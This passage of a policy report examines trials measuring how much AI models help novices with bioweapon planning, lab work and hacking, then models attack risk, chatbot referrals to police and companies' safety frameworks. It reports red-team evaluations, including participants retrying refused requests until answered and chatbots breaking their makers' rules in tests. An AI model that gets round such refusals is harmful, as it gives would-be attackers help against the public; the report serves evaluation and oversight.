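A similar exercise in 2025, with much better models, found a much larger gain. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a list of key steps.

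The control group averaged 25%, people using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these gains as ratios to the control group's score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

With such small groups, luck could account for part of this. Anthropic gives a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points on each average. If the margins are standard errors, which is the most cautious reading, the 38-point gain from Opus 4 is about twice its own standard error:

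38 / √(13² + 13²) ≈ 2.1.

In that case, chance could plausibly explain the 17-point gain from Sonnet 4 but probably not the gain from Opus 4. If the margins instead describe the spread between individual participants, chance probably does not explain either gain.

Every participant made critical errors, even with Opus 4. Anthropic also says written trials are substantially weaker proxies for real situations, which involve hands-on knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

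*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* describes a far larger trial with 527 teams in three groups. Specialists judged the results without knowing which teams had used AI, and overall uplift was below the study's threshold. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a real gain can still fall below a threshold.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest hands-on trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of laboratory tasks without instruction. Seventy-six could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

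Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a large gain from the models of that time is unlikely. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points.

The ratio of completion rates with and without AI is much less certain, because so few people finished. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, but also with AI more than doubling it.

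AI may still have helped with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, and on one task its members succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

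Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what a correct movement looks like, which may be hard to learn from text.

### Trials at a computer

AI helped beginners more when they could do all the work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI raised beginners' accuracy on test questions from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4. The exception was a test that required long written answers, on which people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

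*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, using harmless tasks, that randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks chosen to go beyond their training. The apprentices were not complete beginners, and the gains were generally larger among those who knew more about AI. An attacker with a technical hobby might therefore gain more than one without, at least on computer work.

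However, AI doesn't guarantee a large gain even when the work is done on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people. RAND gave half of them AI and asked everyone to attempt three exercises, each a chain of tasks. Most of the estimated gains in finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

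On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically skilled people. Novices benefited most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task.

Safeguards probably reduced the gains in this trial. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety filters, so the two trials measured slightly different things.

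### Project Fetch and its repeat

Anthropic's Project Fetch comes closest to testing whether AI helps non-specialists use an unfamiliar machine. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks with its robot dog, and the team without Claude completed six. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information it found online and gave up on the easiest connection method too soon. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the result probably understates how much Claude helped with this step.

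Claude helped less with other tasks. The team without it took less time to write a program for steering the robot, although the program written with Claude was easier to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

Anthropic's repeat in June 2026 found the same obstacle. The newer model, working alone, completed the earlier steps far faster than either team, but it also failed to make the robot fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. People with a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. Anthropic thinks the models of the time could probably do it too, with more time and better tools.

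Project Fetch is too small to estimate uplift reliably, but it illustrates how AI can greatly speed up most of a job while the last part remains unfinished.

### Plans compared with finished work

The gain was much larger in the planning trial than in the laboratory trial, partly because the researchers scored the two trials differently. Anthropic gave marks for partial success, whereas Active Site's main result counted only people who completed all the core tasks. The table shows four of the trials scored both ways.

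| Trial | Partial progress | Finishing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans, 2025 | 63% of marks with Opus 4, 25% without AI | Critical errors by everyone |
| Laboratory work, 2025 | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Hacking exercises, 2025–26 | Largest gains on novices' first questions | No clear gain overall |
| Robot dog, 2025 | Seven of eight tasks with AI, six without | Neither team |

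The planning trial would have found no uplift by the laboratory trial's standard, because nobody in either group wrote a plan free of critical errors. This is a good reason to measure success at several points in a task, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. A single pass mark can hide progress, and an average score can make a plan that would fail look close to success.

The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The gain was about 2.5-fold for the plans and 1.4-fold for a typical laboratory task. Better models are unlikely to be the only reason, because Opus 4 was among the models available in both trials. The two ratios measure different things and have wide margins of error, but a larger gain for plans makes sense. A person can copy a chatbot's answer into a plan, but following the same answer by hand takes skill, and they may not notice when something goes wrong.

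### Why the results age

Developers release new models faster than researchers can test them. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, according to METR, and the results did not appear until February 2026. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's article, by one of the trial's researchers, proposes a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing several models in the same trial would add little to it.

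Whether newer models would change the laboratory result depends on why AI helped so little in 2025. Newer models could help a lot if participants had the manual skill but got bad advice, though they might make little difference if participants lacked that skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found evidence that bad advice was the problem. The 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at handling badly written questions.

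Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find more uplift. This seems likely, but better answers to the same questions don't show how many more beginners would finish. Some would still struggle with the practical work. Others would not ask the right question, and such habits may change more slowly than the models do. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped the chatbot find their mistakes.

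Comparing two models directly is a cheaper way to keep up with new models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The total gain over having no AI remains unknown.

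A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of substantial uplift. A better model will probably still help people with the tasks an older one helped with, unless its safeguards are stricter, and it might also help with tasks the older one didn't. The RAND and OpenAI results from 2024 are therefore useful as history but very weak evidence about models in late 2026. The 2025 trials are better evidence, though they too probably understate what current models can do.

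### Applying the results to attacks on leaders

None of the ratios from these trials can be used to estimate uplift in an attack on a political leader. The gap between a good plan and a finished task is more likely to apply to such an attack, because it appeared in the laboratory, in the hacking exercises and with the robot. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that terrorists who get help with planning still need to get materials, build something and use it without being caught, and that there is still little evidence that AI has improved the outcomes of attacks.

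That paper also warns that the gap may narrow as AI systems gain access to purchasing sites, robots and other equipment. The repeat of Project Fetch gives this some support. In 2025 a model could not connect to a robot, and its successor later did so within minutes, although a researcher had provided the robot and plugged in the cable.

The skills are less likely to carry over. Active Site's participants had to learn delicate procedures over several weeks, and Project Fetch's teams had to program a machine. Many past attackers of public figures needed neither skill. AI gave Project Fetch's teams the greatest advantage in connecting to the hardware, but that might not help someone flying an ordinary commercial drone at all, since they don't have to write software for it. The trials would be more relevant to an attacker who faced an unfamiliar technical problem.

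The baseline also differs. Only 6.6% of Active Site's internet group finished, which left plenty of room for AI to help. People without formal weapons training attacked American public figures long before chatbots, and roughly one in five recorded attempts on national leaders worldwide succeeded. Most of the others probably did not fail for lack of information. An attacker also has to find and pay for equipment, but the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not measure whether AI helps with that.

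The difficulty of a laboratory procedure also stays fixed during an attempt, whereas police and bodyguards respond to what an attacker does and can use AI too. A gain measured on a fixed task could therefore shrink or disappear against people trying to prevent the attack.

Even so, the trials don't necessarily overstate uplift for attackers. Active Site's participants could try each task as often as they liked, so a chatbot that prevented an early mistake only saved them some time. An attacker whom the police arrest after one failure doesn't get another try. On the task where AI users succeeded sooner, they also needed fewer attempts, and that advantage could matter more outside the laboratory.

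The trials also don't measure whether AI changes how many people attempt an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that AI planning help could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. Researchers can measure only the success rate, because they give every participant the same task and pay many of them to keep going. The "onboarding" effect in the hacking trial suggests that AI may keep novices from giving up at the start. But those novices had volunteered for a legal exercise, so their persistence is weak evidence about whether someone with a grudge would go from thinking about an attack to preparing one.

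## From an easier task to a greater risk

Even a perfect trial of one attack step would leave out most of what determines the risk. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, how many of them someone stops in time, and how well the rest do at every other step. The expected number of successful attacks in a given period is

R = N × (1 − d) × s,

where N is the number of people who start preparing an attack, d is the share whom someone discovers and stops, and s is the share of the others who succeed. If an attack has several stages and all of them have to go right, s is the product of the success rates at each stage.

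An uplift study measures a change in one of the rates that make up s. AI could also raise or lower either N or d.

### A gain at one stage

Suppose 100 people start preparing an attack and the police stop half of them. The other 50 have to get through stages A, B and C, with success rates of 80%, 50% and 50%. Then s, the share who get through all three stages, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so 10 people succeed. These numbers are invented, and 100 is far more than the two or three attempts on national leaders in an average year.

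AI now raises success at stage A from 80% to 100%. A trial of stage A would correctly measure an uplift of 1.25, or 20 percentage points. If nothing else changes, s rises to 0.25 and 12.5 people succeed on average. But suppose that using AI also leaves traces, which raise the share whom the police stop from 50% to 60%. The number still at large then falls from 50 to 40, a factor of 0.8, and 10 people succeed on average (40 × 0.25). The overall risk is the same as without AI, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

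If the police were already stopping a share d of attackers, they would have to stop a share 1 − (1 − d)/U to cancel an uplift of U. The higher d is, the smaller the rise needed. With an uplift of 1.25, discovery would have to rise from 10% to 28%, from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 92%. Small falls in discovery also matter more when d is high, because few attackers are at large to begin with. If the police stop 88% of attackers instead of 90%, the number at large grows by a fifth.

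The effect of AI also depends on how many attackers already succeed at the stage where it helps. At stage A, where 80% already succeed, AI can multiply success by at most 1.25. A gain of 20 percentage points at stage B, from 50% to 70%, would multiply the overall success rate by 1.4, and the same gain at a stage where only 10% succeed would triple it.

Multiplying the rates assumes that people who get through stage A only because of AI do as well in later stages as everyone else, but they may well do worse. If their chance of getting through B and C is half the usual 25%, AI multiplies the overall success rate by 1.125 instead of 1.25. But AI might also help a little at every stage, and a 10% relative increase in the success rate at each of three stages would multiply the overall rate by 1.33.

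The calculation also assumes that the ten extra people the police stop are as likely to succeed as the others. But careless people are probably easier to catch and less likely to succeed. If all ten would have failed anyway, 12.5 attacks still succeed. So the extra discovery probably prevents between zero and 2.5 successful attacks.

### More people trying

Attackers can only get so good at any one stage, but the number of people who try has no comparable limit. If AI made nobody more capable but encouraged 30 more people to try, 130 would try, the police would stop 65, and 13 would succeed. That is slightly worse than the result of perfecting stage A.

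| Invented scenario | People who try | Not stopped | Success rate of those | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| AI perfects stage A | 100 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| AI perfects stage A, police stop 60% | 100 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| AI only encourages 30 more people | 130 | 65 | 20% | 13 |
| AI perfects stage A, but talks 20 people out of it | 80 | 40 | 25% | 10 |

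The thirty extra people could come from a much larger group who have thought about violence. If 10,000 people have thought about it and 1% of them normally go further, AI would have to lead only another 0.3% to do so. Chatbots could also discourage people from violence. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion app may have both encouraged and discouraged him.

A change this small would be very hard to measure. An experiment would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3%, and no ethics board would allow an experiment on whether chatbots encourage violence. People whom a chatbot has persuaded to attack may also be less determined than those who decided on their own, so 30% more attempts need not mean 30% more successful attacks. Nobody knows how large the effect of encouragement is, or even its direction, but a study that finds no gain in skill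 doesn't rule out such an effect.

### Whether using a chatbot gets attackers caught

Many of the attackers in the Secret Service's study had revealed something about their intentions to people they knew. Some people now tell a chatbot such things. This makes discovery more likely if the company notices and reports it, but less likely if they would otherwise have told a brother or a colleague who would have called the police.

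In a 2026 Florida case, a report from OpenAI led to an arrest. In March, a 25-year-old former financial analyst began writing to ChatGPT about a recent break-up, and his messages turned into threats to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning, not vague venting.

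Deputies then visited the woman, who had kept many of the harassing messages he had sent directly to her. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking. He received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for the first two, as Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* also reports.

The referral probably led to an earlier arrest, although the woman might eventually have gone to the police herself. Nobody can say whether the man would have carried out his threats. The case also provides no evidence about uplift, because the records the officer saw contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Police may need only a suspect's messages to make an arrest, but researchers would also need the chatbot's replies to judge whether it helped him.

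Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and injured about 25 before taking her own life. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, although staff had been alarmed enough to consider it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by WYSU (2026).

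O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which was then the standard for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account despite its system for spotting banned users, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. It is unclear whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack eight months later, since that would have depended on what the police could lawfully do with it.

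Discovery through a chatbot needs several things to go right. Suppose that 80% of the 50 attackers whom the police would otherwise miss use a monitored chatbot, and half of those reveal what they intend. Suppose also that the system flags 80% of those, reviewers refer 80% of the flagged cases, and the police act in time on 80% of the referrals. Then the police catch

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 20%

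of the attackers they would have missed, enough to raise total discovery from 50% to 60%. If reviewers refer only one flagged case in ten, the police catch under 3%, and AI's gain at stage A is almost intact, with about 12.2 successful attacks instead of 12.5. The standard for referral can therefore matter as much as the quality of the detection software.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months" earlier and made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The timing suggests that OpenAI had loosened its criteria before the shooting but either had not applied the new criteria to old bans or had missed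 this one. Rechecking old cases whenever the criteria change would be an easy improvement.

After the shooting, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated system. It had some reason to act quickly. The Logic reports that Canadian ministers had threatened to change the law if OpenAI didn't improve its protocols.

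By April 2026, OpenAI was notifying police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its statement *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The statement mentions threats against public officials among the kinds of violence that concern the company, but sets no separate standard for them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. In the middle of that quarter, 凤凰网 had described such referrals as still rare. Probably few of them become public. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the figure. It could mean that more users were dangerous, that detection had improved, or that reviewers had become more cautious.

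OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To show whether referrals reduce risk, the report would have to include how many referrals the police found credible, how many were about people the police already knew of, and how many of the users OpenAI flagged but didn't refer later hurt someone. The police hold much of that information, so OpenAI couldn't compile it alone.

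In October OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times. This could remove a source of encouragement, but it could also make the person harder to find if they move to a service that monitors less. That risk would be smaller if someone decided whether to refer the conversation before ChatGPT ended it.

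Less is public about other companies. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to police within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive. Brinsa criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either report.

### Privacy and mistaken referrals

People tell chatbots things they would not tell the police, and most who write about violence are not planning any. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are preparing an attack. Its software flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. Reviewers would receive 90 real cases and about 50,000 false ones, so they would have to read the private conversations of more than 550 harmless people for each attacker flagged. Even careful reviewers would send the police to some innocent people's homes.

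虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Florida case, adds the practical objection that if users fear monitoring, some will censor themselves, and people who might have received help will hide the danger instead. The article compares this with the dilemma American therapists have faced since Tarasoff, the 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Unlike a therapist, though, a company's reviewer doesn't know the person and has only text, which may be a novelist's draft.

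Attackers who censor themselves and stop confiding in a chatbot would be harder to discover, but they would also get less help and encouragement from it. The harm to everyone else is clearer, because a lonely person who only wanted to talk would lose that outlet without anyone becoming safer.

A further objection applies to political leaders, because people often express anger at politicians in violent language without meaning it, and a low threshold for referral could discourage lawful political speech. Direct contacts with the police may be sensible in Canada, but in a country where insulting the president is a crime, the same arrangement could help the government find its critics. A company that operates worldwide needs rules for when to refuse such cooperation as well as when to offer it.

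The law leaves much of this to the companies. The American Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose users' data in an emergency but, as 虎嗅网 notes, sets no detailed safety standard for doing so. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that it has no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

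British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (iNFOnews.ca, 2026) reports that Sharma also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code.

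### Models that nobody monitors

Referrals can't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no company sees the conversations. Suppose that, in the invented example, such a model is worse than the best commercial chatbot and raises success at stage A only to 90%. If no extra people are discovered, 50 remain at large with a success rate of 22.5%, and about 11 attacks succeed, compared with 10 for the better, monitored chatbot. A weaker model can therefore add more risk than a stronger one if using it leaves less evidence.

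Monitoring still has some value, because running a model privately takes some effort and many people who plan violence are not careful. The man in Florida, for example, typed his threats into one of the world's best-known products. Families, colleagues and shopkeepers can also notice warning signs, whichever model a person uses. But referrals will probably become less useful if capable private models become as easy to use as an ordinary app, and they may lose the most value against attackers who are otherwise the most capable.

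### How much uplift should trigger action

No single level of uplift can be the right trigger, because the same uplift adds very different amounts of harm in different cases. If 10 attacks a year each kill one person, an uplift of 1.25 adds 2.5 deaths a year. If a weapon has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and the same uplift adds 250.

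If a company acted only when a model added 250 expected deaths a year, it would not act on attacks that kill one person each unless AI made far more people try them. Only 50 people in the example escape the police, so even if AI made all of them succeed, it would add 40 deaths.

The appropriate trigger for an action also depends on the action's drawbacks. Training a chatbot to refuse to help plan a murder barely affects honest users, so a company needs no evidence of uplift to justify it. Withholding a model deprives everyone of its benefits, so only a large increase in expected harm could justify it. Referring a user to the police should depend on what that user seems to intend, because a person who intends to kill someone is dangerous even if the chatbot has taught them nothing.

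### What the frameworks cover

The large AI companies publish frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to specific capability levels. They revise these documents often, so the version dates matter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates modern chatbots, which avoids the problem of many small increases passing unnoticed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on how its practices fit Californian and EU rules, and described the framework as still the foundation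 of its approach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that can do AI research. The lower weapons threshold was for AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, covered the same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also included an approach to models that might undermine human control.

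The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. The code leaves companies to define most of their own thresholds.

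| Framework | Main subjects | Threshold for conventional attacks on individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical to nuclear weapons, AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical to nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, human control | No |
| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical to nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | No, though companies must look for other systemic risks |

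None of these versions sets a threshold for shootings, bombings or drone attacks on an individual. The companies handle such violence through their usage rules. OpenAI's rules forbid using its products for threats, terrorism or violence, and the company enforces them with automated detection, human review, bans and referrals. Unlike a capability threshold, which is based on what a model could do for anyone, a usage rule depends on what one user appears to be doing.

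Encouragement also falls largely outside the frameworks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and left it to other rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation requires harm on a severe scale, and the EU code describes manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that strengthens one lonely person's resolve to attack a leader would fit neither description well, unless it did the same to many people.

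### Whether to leave such attacks to usage rules

Much of the case for leaving out attacks on leaders comes from OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Attacks on leaders are plainly plausible and irreversible, but they are not new, and one rarely kills thousands of people directly. California's law on frontier AI sets a lower bar for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), but most attacks on one person would fall below that too.

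A capability threshold would also be hard to apply. Many of the skills that could help an attacker are ordinary ones, such as reading, organising and fixing things, and a company couldn't remove them from a model without making it useless. Without controlled trials of AI and conventional attacks, a company would also have little basis for setting a numerical threshold today.

Supporters of the present arrangement could add that companies will notice small-scale misuse early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, similarly predicts that small-scale biological, chemical and cyber misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse. It also points out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. The argument is weaker for attacks on individuals, because a successful attack on a prime minister would itself be the small-scale misuse that was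 supposed to serve as a warning. A company also could not withdraw an open-weight model after noticing misuse.

Counting only direct deaths also understates the potential harm. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off a crisis that led to the First World War, though historians still argue about whether the war would have come anyway. Most attacks on politicians have no such effect, but an attack on a leader has a small chance of consequences as severe as any in OpenAI's framework. A proper estimate of expected harm would have to include that chance, even if only roughly.

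A more practical weakness of usage rules is that outsiders can't easily tell how well they work. Companies publish evaluations of their models' biological capabilities, but they can have a usage rule against violence without any such evaluation, and chatbots have broken their makers' rules in repeated tests. The public learned of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account only after eight people had died.

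A formal threshold for conventional attacks would probably do little good at present. It would rest on a guess, and companies would most likely respond to crossing it with better refusals and monitoring, which are already worth having. The case for measurement is stronger. When companies test a major model, they could include harmless proxy tasks for planning and practical work, and publish the results next to their figures on referrals. If uplift on those tasks rose sharply from one model to the next, companies would have a reason to strengthen detection before anyone attacked a leader.
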